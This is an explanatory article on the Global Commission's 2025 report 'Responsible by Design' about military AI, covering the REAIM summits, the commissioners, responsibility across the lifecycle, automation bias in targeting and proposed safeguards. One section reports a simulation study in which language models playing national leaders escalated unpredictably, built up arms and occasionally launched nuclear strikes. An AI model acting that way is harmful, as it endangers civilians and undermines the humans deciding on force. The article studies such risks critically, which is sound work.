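# "Responsible by Design": the Global Commission's 2025 report on military AI

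## The Commission and the REAIM summits

The Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) published *Responsible by Design*, a guidance report on the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, on 24 September 2025. The Dutch foreign ministry launched the Commission, which consisted of a chair and 17 commissioners, most of them academics. It was not a UN body, and no government has to follow its advice. The Commission's name comes from REAIM, a series of intergovernmental summits on responsible military AI that began in The Hague in 2023. The report's central idea is "responsibility by design", which means that developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical compliance into an AI system, and into the institution using it, from the earliest stage of development.

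Military AI includes far more than weapons. The commissioners divide it into operational uses, which directly support missions, and non-operational ones, which are mostly administration and research. As examples of non-operational use, they cite Britain's Strategic Command, which organises information with a commercial tool called Vantage; Canada's defence research agency, which is exploring AI-made images as training material for detection software; and the United States, South Korea and India, which use AI in personnel work. Decision-support systems are used closer to the fighting. They analyse data and may recommend actions to a human, who decides. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon system, it selects and attacks targets without further human action.

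For years diplomats talked mainly about autonomous weapons. Since 2016 a group of governmental experts has met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular types of weapon. *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, Just Security's account of the 2023 summit, reports that the group produced 11 non-binding principles in 2019 but came no closer to a global ban, despite pressure from several states. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a formal decision.

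Even if negotiators there had agreed on a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would probably not have covered software that only recommends targets. For example, a program might sift intercepted calls and drone footage and give an officer a list of people to strike. The program is not an autonomous weapon because the officer approves each attack, but civilians still die if the list is wrong. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, including the protection of civilians, already applies to such an attack. But governments had no regular forum for working out what that law requires of the people who build, buy and use the software.

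### Two summits and two non-binding texts

The Dutch foreign and defence ministries held the first REAIM summit on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. About 2,000 people came. Roughly 25 panels were open to the public, and on the second day representatives of 80 states met in private. The organisers had not invited Russia.

The summit produced a four-page REAIM Call to Action (2023). Its supporters admit that they cannot fully anticipate what AI will do in military use, promise to work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions, and invite states to write national strategies. One of its 25 points describes the practical dilemma well: a state that adopts AI late may be at a military disadvantage, while one that adopts it early, without enough research and testing, may cause unintended harm. Most of the other points only recognise, welcome or encourage something.

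China and the United States both endorsed the Call. India, Brazil and South Africa attended the summit but did not endorse it. Just Security counted 57 endorsing states, the Commission gives 58, and Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* gives more than 60. Human rights experts and academics immediately objected that the Call was not legally binding, Reuters reported. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called its commitments weak. A month later RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, criticized the Call for containing no concrete plans, ignoring the differences between kinds of military AI, and lacking a multi-stakeholder drafting process. At the same summit, the United States launched a separate political declaration with 12 guidelines, which Just Security judged more specific and more ambitious than the Call.

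The plan for the Commission also dates from this summit. The Government of the Netherlands wrote in *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023) that the Commission would raise awareness, clarify how to define military AI, determine how states and companies could develop and deploy it responsibly, and set out the conditions for governing it effectively. That remit partly addressed the first two of RSIS's complaints.

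Seoul hosted the second summit on 9 and 10 September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as partners. Its outcome document, the REAIM Blueprint for Action (2024), is more firmly worded than that of the first summit. It lists uses that could deserve particular attention: AI-enabled weapons, decision support for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. It rules out any transfer of responsibility or accountability to machines and calls for the relevant personnel to be able to understand, explain and trace an AI system's outputs. It also encourages effective legal reviews and the exchange of lessons between states.

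None of this has legal force either, as Joyce Lee noted in a Reuters report, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. China had been one of the most important supporters of the earlier text. A few months later, RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) argued that the Blueprint would achieve nothing for governance unless countries put resources behind it.

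Accounts differ on how many states joined the Blueprint at Seoul. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 61 in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), dated 12 September, two days after the summit closed. South Korea gave 63 in a statement to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee later that autumn, and the Commission uses that figure. The Blueprint ends with an open invitation to states to join, so two more governments probably did so in between. The Call to Action has a similar invitation, which may also explain the difference between 57 and 58.

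South Korea and the Netherlands then took the subject to the UN. On 6 November 2024 the disarmament committee adopted their resolution, the UN's first specifically on military AI, as South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *ROK-led Resolution on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2024). The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and other interested groups. The Commission, by then a few months into its work, was among those that replied.

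### The chair and the commissioners

Byung-se Yun, a former foreign minister of South Korea, became chair in early 2024. The Commission was originally meant to have two chairs. Edinburgh Law School's *Professor Nehal Bhuta joins the Netherlands’ Global Commission on Responsible AI* (2024) still described Yun as a co-chair that September, but the published report names only Yun as chair. The table groups the 17 commissioners by main field and lists the region the secretariat assigned to each in HCSS's *GC REAIM World Map*.

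| Field | Commissioners |
|---|---|
| Computer science and engineering | Missy Cummings (North America), Balaraman Ravindran (Asia), Stuart Russell (North America), Toby Walsh (Oceania), Bruce Watson (Africa), Yi Zeng (Asia) |
| Law | Nehal Bhuta (Europe), Thompson Chengeta (Africa), Mary Ellen O'Connell (North America), Jimena Sofia Viveros Alvarez (Central America) |
| Security and international relations | Denise Garcia (Latin America), Michael Horowitz (North America), Pak Shun Ng (Asia), Kenneth Payne (Europe) |
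| Ethics, data protection and foresight | Patricia Adusei-Poku (Africa), Saeed Aldhaheri (Middle East), Jeroen van den Hoven (Europe) |

The commissioners are geographically diverse, though somewhat less so than their regional labels suggest. Five of the 17 hold posts at American universities, including Garcia, who teaches at Northeastern University in Boston. Chengeta, listed under Africa, works at a law school in Liverpool. China has one commissioner, Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Russia has none.

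Several of the best-known members had disagreed for years about autonomous weapons. Among those who wanted restrictions, Walsh helped organise a 2015 open letter by AI researchers calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Russell signed it and later helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny drones that hunt people down. Garcia had urged governments to ban such weapons before anyone fielded them, and O'Connell, an international lawyer, had argued for a treaty against autonomous killing.

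In 2014, the political scientist Horowitz and the defence analyst Paul Scharre warned that a broad ban might cover precision-guided weapons that spare civilians. Horowitz later worked at the Pentagon, which revised its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023. The directive doesn't forbid these weapons, but it assigns responsibility for developing and using them and sets guidelines to reduce the risk of failures.

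Russell also had doubts about the whole enterprise. At the Hague summit, Just Security reported, Russell asked whether an approach built on "responsible AI" would inevitably fail to prevent ethically problematic military uses and their consequences. Russell nonetheless joined the Commission and helped lead one of its workstreams. It is unclear from the record whether Russell had a change of mind or decided it was better to argue from inside.

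A report that both camps could sign was always likely to focus on what they had in common. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, suggested as much at a UN event the following month. According to *Responsible by Design* (2025), a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), he praised the report for practical recommendations that all states should be able to support. That breadth is useful to diplomats, but it also gives readers some reason to look closely at where the commissioners disagreed before they started.

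### How the commissioners wrote it

The Commission had an initial term of two years. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, served as its secretariat at the Dutch foreign ministry's request. HCSS supplied three people, including Sofia Romansky, who coordinated the project and kept the working text as penholder. The commissioners met in Washington in July 2024, Seoul in September, Stellenbosch in South Africa in November, Abu Dhabi in May 2025 and The Hague in June. The Washington and Hague meetings coincided with NATO summits in those cities. According to HCSS's *Fifth GC REAIM Meeting The Hague during the 2025 NATO Summit* (2025), the secretariat was already finalising the report by the Hague meeting.

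An advisory group of 31 experts contributed material to the process. Some of them wrote policy notes on topics such as generative AI in weapon systems and the testing of autonomous weapons. The British foreign ministry funded the series, but the experts chose their own topics, and HCSS's *GC REAIM Publications* states that the notes do not represent the views of the Commission as a whole. The report nevertheless draws on the notes. For example, the commissioners cite one by Herwin Meerveld and Roy Lindelauf, whose framework yields 75 distinct contexts for military AI, when they argue that the use of a system depends on where, for what activity and at what level of conflict a force employs it.

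Five commissioners formed the drafting committee: Chengeta, Garcia, Horowitz, van den Hoven and Viveros Alvarez. They included a long-standing advocate of a ban and a well-known sceptic. Three of the experts, Zena Assaad, Ariel Conn and Jessica Dorsey, reviewed the wording throughout.

An earlier document, GC REAIM's *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, was the Commission's 2025 response to the UN resolution. Chengeta wrote the first draft, and other members amended it. The submission makes no concrete proposals, because the members were still deliberating, and its wording is careful about who holds each view. It says that "a number of" commissioners and experts regard AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons as a red line, and that "there are views" that some systems could create accountability gaps, in which nobody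 clearly answers for an unlawful act.

On other points the submission states the Commission's views without such qualifiers. It warns that swarms of anti-personnel devices could become a new category of weapons of mass destruction, as Russell had argued for years. It also holds that existing law provides a solid foundation for regulating AI, and that binding regimes are "challenging for general purpose technologies". Advocates of a new treaty might disagree with that last point. One idea under discussion was an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, meant to reduce the risk that states miscalculate when autonomous systems meet.

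Outsiders had two chances to comment. In February and March 2025 the Commission ran what it called a red-teaming exercise, in which invited critics look for weaknesses in a draft. In July and August it ran a "silent procedure". Diplomats use a similar term, "silence procedure", for a process in which a text is adopted unless someone objects before a deadline. The Commission thanks all the commenters in one list, without saying who took part in which round. The list includes ten defence and foreign ministries, the AI safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf, and staff of the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the NATO Innovation Fund and the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

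### Independence from governments

The ten ministries that commented on the draft belong to the governments of the Netherlands, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Spain, Kenya and Singapore. All six governments have hosted or co-hosted a REAIM summit, so they were already invested in the process. Spain's summit was the third, in 2026. The list includes no ministries from the United States, China, Russia or India.

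Governments were involved in other ways too. According to Edinburgh Law School, the Dutch foreign ministry invited Bhuta to join. The ministry presumably chose other members the same way. The Dutch foreign and defence ministers wrote a foreword. Ng, who co-wrote the report, is a brigadier general in Singapore's defence ministry, which also commented on the draft.

"Responsible by Design" states at the front, however, that it reflects the "independent judgement and deliberations" of the chair and commissioners, who alone are responsible for its views, and that the experts and their employers need not agree with it. This means that no state negotiated the text line by line, as states do with a summit declaration, and nobody can cite it as Dutch or British policy. Eighteen people put their names to it, and several of them had reputations to lose by signing something they thought empty.

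Some of the ministries' comments presumably changed the drafts, perhaps for the better, since a defence ministry knows things about procurement and command that a law professor does not. Telling corrections from softenings would require comparing the successive drafts with the comments. It would also matter a good deal whether the ministries could formally object in the last round or only send remarks.

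The mandate probably influenced the report more than any later edits to the draft. The Dutch government asked how to develop, manufacture and deploy military AI responsibly. By accepting that question, the commission started from the assumption that armed forces will adopt the technology, an assumption that made Russell uneasy in 2023. The commission could still say that some uses should never happen, and it did call for a binding commitment to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands.

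## What "responsibility by design" means

GC REAIM defines responsibility by design as a duty to build legal and ethical compliance into a system throughout its life, from early development to retirement. The duty extends to the institutions that use the system, so buying well-made software isn't enough if an army's staff don't understand it.

The commissioners also give a working version of the idea, which is that somebody must actively design for whatever they say ought to happen. For example, if an officer ought to be able to reject a target that a program recommends, a developer has to show the officer what the recommendation is based on, and the force has to give the officer enough time to read it. Van den Hoven, one of the five drafters, had long worked on this approach in engineering ethics, under the name "design for values".

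The commissioners set out three guiding principles:

1. The development and use of military AI must comply with international law, with widely shared ethical principles as a guide, so as to preserve human life and peace for present and future generations.
2. Design, development and testing must follow structured processes across the whole lifecycle, and these must aim at protecting human agency, responsibility and accountability. In particular, engineers must build systems so that ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions "remains with human operators".
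3. Institutions must support the people who develop and use AI, through training and through features that help them understand and oversee it, so that they can make informed choices.

Few governments would object to the first principle. The other two are more demanding because they make responsibility depend on engineering and working conditions, which take much more work to get right than a sentence in a manual saying that the commander decides.

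### Weapons reviews, lawful design and human control

Armed forces already have one legal check on new technology. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A weapon fails this review if it causes unnecessary suffering, if nobody can direct it at a specific military target or limit its effects, or if it causes widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage.

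Such a review answers a limited question about one item. A program that recommends targets may never be reviewed, because the duty covers only weapons and other "means and methods of warfare", and whether software counts is debatable. The commissioners want to keep these reviews but doubt they are enough now that companies develop so much military technology. Responsibility by design adds duties before the review, when a company is still choosing its data, and after it, when a unit changes how it uses the product.

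"Lawful by design" is a more closely related term. The legal consultancy Article 36 Legal uses it for an initiative to connect companies' development work with national weapons reviews. GC REAIM defines responsibility by design more broadly, to include ethics as well as law and the institution as well as the product. But "Responsible by Design" blurs this distinction in one passage, which treats "compliance, responsibility, or 'lawful by design'" as names for a single approach. A company's lawyers might reasonably conclude from this that the company only has to comply with the law.

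"Meaningful human control" began as a demand that people keep real control over the use of force. In a 2018 paper, Filippo Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven defined it more strictly. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and at least one of those people must understand both what it can do and their own responsibility for its effects. Because this definition includes designers, it overlaps a good deal with responsibility by design, which is the work people do to make a system meet the condition of meaningful human control.

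The CCW expert group's 2025 draft text uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which GC REAIM regards as the latest version of the older phrase. Under this wording, a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, a type of weapon more than 40 states have deployed since the 1980s, may need less supervision than a strike in a city. But the wording doesn't explain how to achieve the right amount of control. The draft also covers only autonomous weapons, and the commissioners extend it to other military AI by analogy.

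### The argument in four steps

The commissioners start from existing law. International humanitarian law applies to every means of warfare "regardless of the technology used", in the words of the CCW draft, so nobody can argue that a system is too new for the rules. But the law doesn't fully settle what it requires of these systems. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage, yet no treaty sets a tolerable error rate for a program that sorts people into fighters and civilians. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, argues that humanitarian law presupposes capacities for judgment that current AI systems lack. The commissioners concede that some rules may need clarifying. They add that states have a duty of due diligence, which obliges them to adopt better methods as experts develop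 them. This duty gives states a reason to keep testing, but each state still chooses its own tolerable error rate.

The next claim is that legal duties stay with people. Responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", in the words of the CCW draft. This is hardly controversial as a statement of law, but a person can have a duty without any way of carrying it out. If an operator relied in good faith on an output that nobody could have known was wrong, a war crimes prosecutor would struggle to prove the necessary state of mind. The same might be true of the commander and the programmer, in which case nobody would be guilty even though all three still had legal duties.

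GC REAIM offers two replies. The first is that a state answers for unlawful acts attributable to it, even if an autonomous system carried out the decision. This is sound, though it doesn't put any individual on trial. The second is that good design should give people the knowledge that makes them answerable. This depends on engineers making systems understandable, and GC REAIM lists opacity among the common limitations of machine learning.

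The third step is to find and reduce risks early, because end users may have little capacity to fix flaws in the system. For example, an operator can't repair training data that contain too few pictures of ambulances, and may never learn of the gap. The commissioners take this step and the reason for it from a framework by IEEE-SA, the standards arm of a large engineering association.

Other flaws appear only in use, such as when an enemy learns to fool a sensor or a unit takes software built for open desert into a crowded town. The commissioners accept that legal considerations in the design can't guarantee accuracy, and their lifecycle includes monitoring, updates and retirement. That answers the objection but makes the term vaguer, because once "design" covers training, use and disposal, responsibility by design comes close to meaning that everyone should do their job properly at every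 stage.

The report concludes that developers and institutions must build in responsibility throughout. One could accept all its premises and conclude instead that some systems should not exist. The political theorist Elke Schwarz raises a related objection in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026). Schwarz thinks we should ask whether present conduct is likely to bring about a more violent future, rather than what would make instruments of violence legally compliant. For example, a force might document and test its targeting software impeccably, then bomb far more often because targets had become so easy to find.

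"Responsible by Design" leaves some room for deciding not to build a system. The first stage of the lifecycle it describes comes before development and includes stating why a force wants the system and examining the ethical trade-offs. The report also asks states to spell out unlawful uses. But responsibility by design contains no test for when to stop, so anyone who wants to rule out a whole class of systems needs a separate prohibition.

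### Who answers for what

GC REAIM separates responsibility under international law from responsibility beyond it, and divides each into duties that people owe in advance and answerability afterwards. Suppose a company's engineers discover before delivery that their model confuses ambulances with troop carriers. At that point, they have at least a moral obligation to fix the fault or warn the buyer. If they keep quiet and a unit using the model destroys an ambulance, answerability covers who deserves blame, who should compensate the victims and who has to explain what happened. International law may hold the state responsible, and perhaps the commander. The engineers may have broken no international rule, but they would still owe an explanation.

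This distinction helps address attacks for which nobody is guilty. Many people can have duties before an attack even if nobody is to blame afterwards, and an armed force can check whether they have carried out those duties without waiting for a disaster.

Legal responsibility differs greatly between the actors. States are responsible for breaches attributable to them. Operators and other combatants can be prosecuted for war crimes, but prosecutors must still prove their state of mind even when AI was used. Commanders are responsible for violations by people under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the violations and failed to prevent or punish them.

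The commissioners insist that nobody apply this last doctrine, command responsibility, to the relation between a person and a machine, because it rests on authority between humans. Under the doctrine, a commander is liable because a subordinate committed a crime. Software can't commit a crime or be punished by a court martial, so treating it as a subordinate would either leave the commander's liability without a basis or suggest that the program was the real culprit. A commander who orders an attack based on a bad recommendation is answerable for their own decision. The commissioners accept that AI may change relations between the humans in the chain of command, and that lawyers may need to adjust parts of the doctrine as a result.

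Companies have the lightest obligations. The commissioners say that international law imposes no direct liability on them, and write only that developers "should" adopt responsibility by design. This fits poorly with the third step of the argument, which is that many of the worst flaws arise during development, when companies make most of the choices. The commissioners want states to impose duties on suppliers when they buy, but this remedy depends on how well the contracts work.

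The second guiding principle makes matters worse by leaving ultimate responsibility with "human operators". Elsewhere, "Responsible by Design" calls responsibility distributed, joint or shared, and traces it through policymakers, buyers, developers and commanders. Its account of the lifecycle uses "operators" for the people who employ a system on a mission, and lists commanders and developers separately. The principle may use the word more loosely, for humans in general. But if it means the same people, it gives ultimate responsibility to those whom the third step describes as least able to correct a flaw. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a position a "moral crumple zone", where the nearest human takes the blame for a failure that others built in. Replacing "human operators" with "the humans responsible at each stage" would remove the conflict.

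### Decision support in targeting

The commissioners' main test case is the decision-support system. They sort its functions into describing a situation, predicting what will happen and recommending what to do. Singapore's armed forces, for example, have been testing and gradually introducing a command system that matches weapons to targets and proposes strike options. Militaries have also reportedly used decision-support systems widely in Gaza and in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

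Software that recommends targets can weaken an officer's judgment even when a human still approves each strike and the law appears to be satisfied. Suppose a program proposes a building as a target and estimates that five civilians will die. An officer who accepts this despite contrary evidence shows automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's recommendation uncritically. If the officer stops weighing the case because the program seems to have done so already, that is cognitive offloading. If the officer then learns that a family has moved in and raises the estimate from five to seven, when a fresh count would give twelve, psychologists call this anchoring. After a few years of such work, the staff may no longer be able to assess proportionality without the software, which "Responsible by Design" calls deskilling.

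These failures need different remedies. Asking officers for their own estimate before they see the program's might reduce anchoring, but it would do less to prevent deskilling. To keep their skills, officers need regular practice without the program.

Researchers have long studied automation bias in aviation. "Responsible by Design" cites a study from the late 1990s in which Kathleen Mosier and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights where automated aids failed or misled them. Making some pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This second finding came from a later analysis of the data and doesn't prove that feeling accountable caused the difference. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that a military force can eliminate automation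 bias by naming a person responsible for each decision.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied the question in a national security setting. It gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task in which they could change their first answer. Before deciding whether to change it, all but a control group received advice said to come from a human analyst or an AI algorithm. Some were given more reason than others to be confident in that source. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most.

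If the same pattern holds in armies, a short introductory course could lead officers to trust AI more than no course at all. That is far from certain, because the respondents were members of the public with no lives at stake, and the experiment measured their knowledge of AI without changing it. They also read a description of an algorithm, which is very different from questioning a fluent language model for an hour.

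Newer warnings are mostly about speed. At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, critics said that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Introducing a special issue of the *Australian Army Journal*, Assaad, Dorsey and Renic add that AI may change the "choice architecture" of military decisions, meaning which options an officer sees, how they appear and how long the officer has to choose. This matters because even a careful officer can't choose an option that the software never displayed. Two of these three editors had reviewed the commissioners' wording.

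### The claim of a "war bias"

The commissioners urge everyone to base claims about AI's risks on evidence, but they fall short of this in one place. They call it established that autonomous weapon systems have a "war bias" unless they come with high-confidence oversight and transparent design. They cite Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) for the bias, and a LinkedIn post for the exception. The post is by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group that had commented on the draft.

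Rivera and colleagues had language models play the leaders of eight fictional nations over 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from a list of actions ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three scenarios, which began neutrally, with an invasion or with a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons.

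This is a good reason not to let such a model advise a president in a crisis without far more testing. The result has almost no relevance to a drone that recognises vehicles, because the drone doesn't make foreign policy decisions. No human teams played the same scenarios in the study, so it can't show that the models were more warlike than people would have been. Developers have since replaced all five models. The commissioners could have written instead that some language models escalated in simulated crises. This would not have weakened their argument for responsibility by design, which doesn't depend on models being biased towards war.

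### Four design techniques

To show that the idea can guide engineers, GC REAIM describes four techniques but reports no military trial of any of them.

Team design patterns divide work so that humans set the goals and make the morally significant decisions, while the system chooses how to carry them out. This technique has some experimental support from medicine. In a 2021 study, Jasper van der Waa and colleagues asked health professionals to work with a software agent on a simulated triage task, with too few resources to treat every patient. The professionals felt in control when they quickly saw the consequences of the agent's choices, but felt less control and less responsibility when the consequences came much later. A targeting officer may likewise wait days to learn who was in a building, or never find out. The health professionals also made little use of the agent's explanations during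 the task, although they called them useful afterwards.

Preset moral limits are boundaries that developers define in advance and the system cannot cross, like the protections that stop an airliner's computer from accepting a dangerous manoeuvre. The aviation record is encouraging, but aircraft have instruments to measure speed and angle, while no instrument measures whether a person is a civilian. A ban on striking hospitals protects only the hospitals that the system recognises. Geographical limits are easier to enforce. The commissioners cite work on preset limits by Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, which uses automated vehicles and hiring software as examples.

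"Defeaters" are evidence that gives an operator grounds to question or override an output. A screen might warn that the imagery is nine days old, or that another sensor disagrees. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false. Petrov had something like a defeater, because the system reported only a handful of missiles, which made little sense as a first strike. Research on automation bias motivates building such signals into software, but the case for doing so is mainly philosophical. The busy professionals in Van der Waa's study mostly ignored explanations, so people under pressure may ignore defeaters too. The commissioners recommend the technique "when operationally viable", which could exempt the fastest decisions, where operators are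 most likely to defer to the machine.

In the last technique, the system flags a hard choice, one in which no option is clearly better, and passes it to a human. The technique draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on such choices and is supported by argument rather than field results. To flag a hard case, a system must first recognise it, which may take much of the moral judgment that the technique is supposed to reserve for people. If the system flags too many cases, officers will start approving them by habit, and if it flags too few, they may assume that every unflagged strike is an easy case.

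Chateigner's study of eight documented cases from 1988 to 2025 gives developers some reason to combine the techniques. Chateigner asked whether governance measures such as named accountability roles and audits with undisclosed benchmarks would have helped, and concluded that each addressed a known type of failure but none was enough alone. But these are judgments about what would have happened, and the measures differ from GC REAIM's four safeguards. A direct test would give officers the same simulated targets with and without the techniques, under realistic time pressure, and count the planted errors they caught.

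## What the report asks of states, militaries and companies

GC REAIM makes five core recommendations:

1. Anchor the development and use of military AI in ethical principles and international law.
2. Agree, in legally binding form, that humans will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.
3. Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility across the system lifecycle, with training and rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV) to support them.
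4. Set up a permanent international dialogue on military AI that includes states, companies and civil society.
5. Build a central network of experts to share knowledge and help states develop their capacity.

A government can carry out recommendations 1 and 3 largely by itself, and most of the detailed advice to armed forces and companies builds on those two.

In Recommendation 1, the report asks states to translate legal and ethical principles in enough detail to identify which uses of AI are unlawful, and to write technical, operational and organisational guidelines. This is a lot of work. For example, the law requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, so states would have to decide whether software may classify a man as a fighter because he is carrying a long object near a military truck, and how much other evidence is needed. The recommendation doesn't list unlawful uses,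 which is understandable because states have joined different treaties. But two armies could both follow it and still treat that man differently.

The commissioners use the strong word "guarantee" in recommendation 3, but the methods they propose are mostly mild. States should identify the key points for intervening in a project, give companies positive incentives to adopt responsibility by design, and set up mechanisms for legal evaluation, training, testing and monitoring compliance. The recommendation mentions no penalties. The duties they want states to place on suppliers have more force, because a company that can't show early in procurement that it has reduced the risks may lose the sale.

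### Which uses to govern first

The commissioners rated 12 kinds of military activity on four criteria to decide which uses of AI need governing first. They asked how much each use differs from civilian ones and how much it involves safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill people, cause serious damage or wreck a mission. They also asked how heavily the use depends on machine learning and how far a failure could spread through systems that interact with one another. The table gives their ratings for four of the activities.

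| Activity | Difference from civilian use | Safety-critical involvement | Dependence on machine learning | Risk from interacting systems | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command, control and communications | High | High | High | High | High |
| Human augmentation | Moderate to high | High | Moderate, but growing | Moderate | High |
| Logistics | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Lower |
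| Health and medicine | Low | High | Moderate | Low | Lower |

The commissioners prioritised four areas: command, control and communications; intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance; platforms and weapons systems; and cyber and information operations. They also rated human augmentation, which includes virtual-reality tools and brain–robot interfaces for soldiers, a high priority, but left it off the list of four, apparently because other categories cover many of the same issues.

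The commissioners give no rule for combining the ratings. In practice, how much an activity differs from civilian use almost entirely determines its priority. All five activities rated high or moderate-to-high on that criterion became high priorities, and none of the five rated low did. Medicine is the only activity with a high safety rating that did not become a high priority, and the commissioners attribute this to its overlap with civilian practice.

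That reasoning holds if civilian regulators already check the same products, but it is less convincing for ReFit, one of the commissioners' examples. ReFit is an algorithm that controls a patient's resuscitation using live readings from the body. A fault in it could kill a wounded soldier far from any hospital, where civilian safeguards may not apply. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) by Goussac and Boulanin (2026), also leaves out health and logistics, but it gives the clearer reason that operational uses raise specific concerns under international law that most support functions do not.

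The ranking is therefore most useful as a guide to where the law of armed conflict needs attention. A defence ministry that wanted to know where AI was most likely to hurt people would need its own rule, for instance that a high safety rating always triggers a review. It might also want to redo the scoring, since the ratings are collective judgments the commissioners reached through meetings and drafting, and another panel might rate logistics differently.

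### Five activities and an invented drone

The commissioners' lifecycle, which also comes from the IEEE-SA framework, has nine stages. The first four are initial planning, research and development, procurement, and TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation). The next two prepare the people who will use the system and make sure that political and strategic leaders understand it. Operational commanders then bring it into service, tactical units use it, and finally someone decides whether to reuse, update or retire it. The stages can overlap or change order. The commissioners care more that five activities continue throughout the lifecycle.

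An invented example shows what the report's recommendations might involve. An army wants a small drone whose software spots armoured vehicles in live video and marks them on a screen for an operator, who decides whether to attack.

Legal and ethical evaluation starts during initial planning. Lawyers and ethicists help identify the laws, policies and standards that apply, and the project team plans how to meet them at every later stage. For the drone, this should produce a list of design requirements, each tied to a legal duty. The law forbids attacks on soldiers who have surrendered, so one requirement might be that the software warn the operator when it detects people with their hands up beside a vehicle. The army might also decide to use the drone only in open country. If the evaluation fails, the first sign may be that the training data has no footage of surrendering crews, because no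 requirement called for it.

The next activity is to document responsibility. The commissioners want a formal map of who does what, a system for reporting incidents, and an audit trail that covers model settings, datasets, software patches, outputs and the points where humans intervene. The drone's map would name the officer who approves each software update, and its audit trail would show which version ran on each mission. If the software marks a farmer's tractor and the operator attacks it, these records should show investigators which version was running and who approved it. The commissioners also call for "termination obligations" from the design stage on, but they don't say what should make an army end a project.

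Civilian developers already write model cards, which summarise a model's performance, limits and intended uses. "Responsible by Design" considers these valuable but not enough for militaries, because enemies will try to deceive the system and militaries can't disclose everything about it.

"Responsible by Design" says that training should counter automation bias and the loss of skills, and that a unit's standard procedures should match what its members learned. The commissioners also suggest using something like "human readiness levels", a scale for judging whether a system is ready for people to use. The army might put each drone operator through simulated missions in which instructors plant false marks, and certify only those who catch enough of them. The training would clearly have failed if operators approved the planted marks as readily as the real ones. Procedures could also cause failure,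 for example if a course taught a 30-second check but the unit allowed only four seconds for it.

TEVV is the most technical activity. Testing and evaluation measure how a system performs. Verification checks whether it meets its specification, and validation checks whether it can do the job the force needs done. The commissioners want TEVV for AI to be as robust as for other safety-critical systems, with enough investment that decision-makers can trust an AI system as much as a comparable one without AI. They also ask for standards for data quality, checks after significant updates, legal audits after deployment, and more frequent tests of systems that keep learning in the field.

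The drone's test report should break down its errors by terrain, weather and type of vehicle, because a single figure can be very misleading. Suppose the software correctly marks 95% of tanks and wrongly marks 5% of civilian vehicles. In an area with 20 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it will mark about 19 tanks and 50 civilian vehicles, so nearly three-quarters of its marks will be wrong. In an area with 1,000 tanks and 20 civilian vehicles, almost all its marks will be right. The software could meet its specification in both areas, but proper validation should show that it is dangerous in the first. Counting the wrong marks in service would reveal a validation failure, because there would be far more than the tests predicted.

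The army should use these results in its risk assessment to decide where the drone may fly. The commissioners want standard assessments for military AI that are compatible with civilian ones and more thorough where the level of concern is higher. They cite a Canadian scheme, generally for use outside the military, that sorts automated systems into four levels of impact and requires officials to publish the results. The army might likewise rate its drone separately for open country and for towns, and forbid flights over towns until the software improves. The assessment would have failed if a unit then moved into a town and kept flying under the rating for open country.

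### Separate advice for each group

"Responsible by Design" gives its most concrete guidance to armed forces. They should record the commander's intent for a system at each stage and have procedures that separate intended from unintended uses. When a system produces something unexpected, they should check whether the unit followed its procedures and whether the system is still suitable. Systems should alert their operators to unexpected situations that might threaten the lives of protected persons, such as civilians or the wounded. The report also encourages secure channels for operators to report misuse and calls for a formal disposal procedure that covers wiping data and dismantling hardware.

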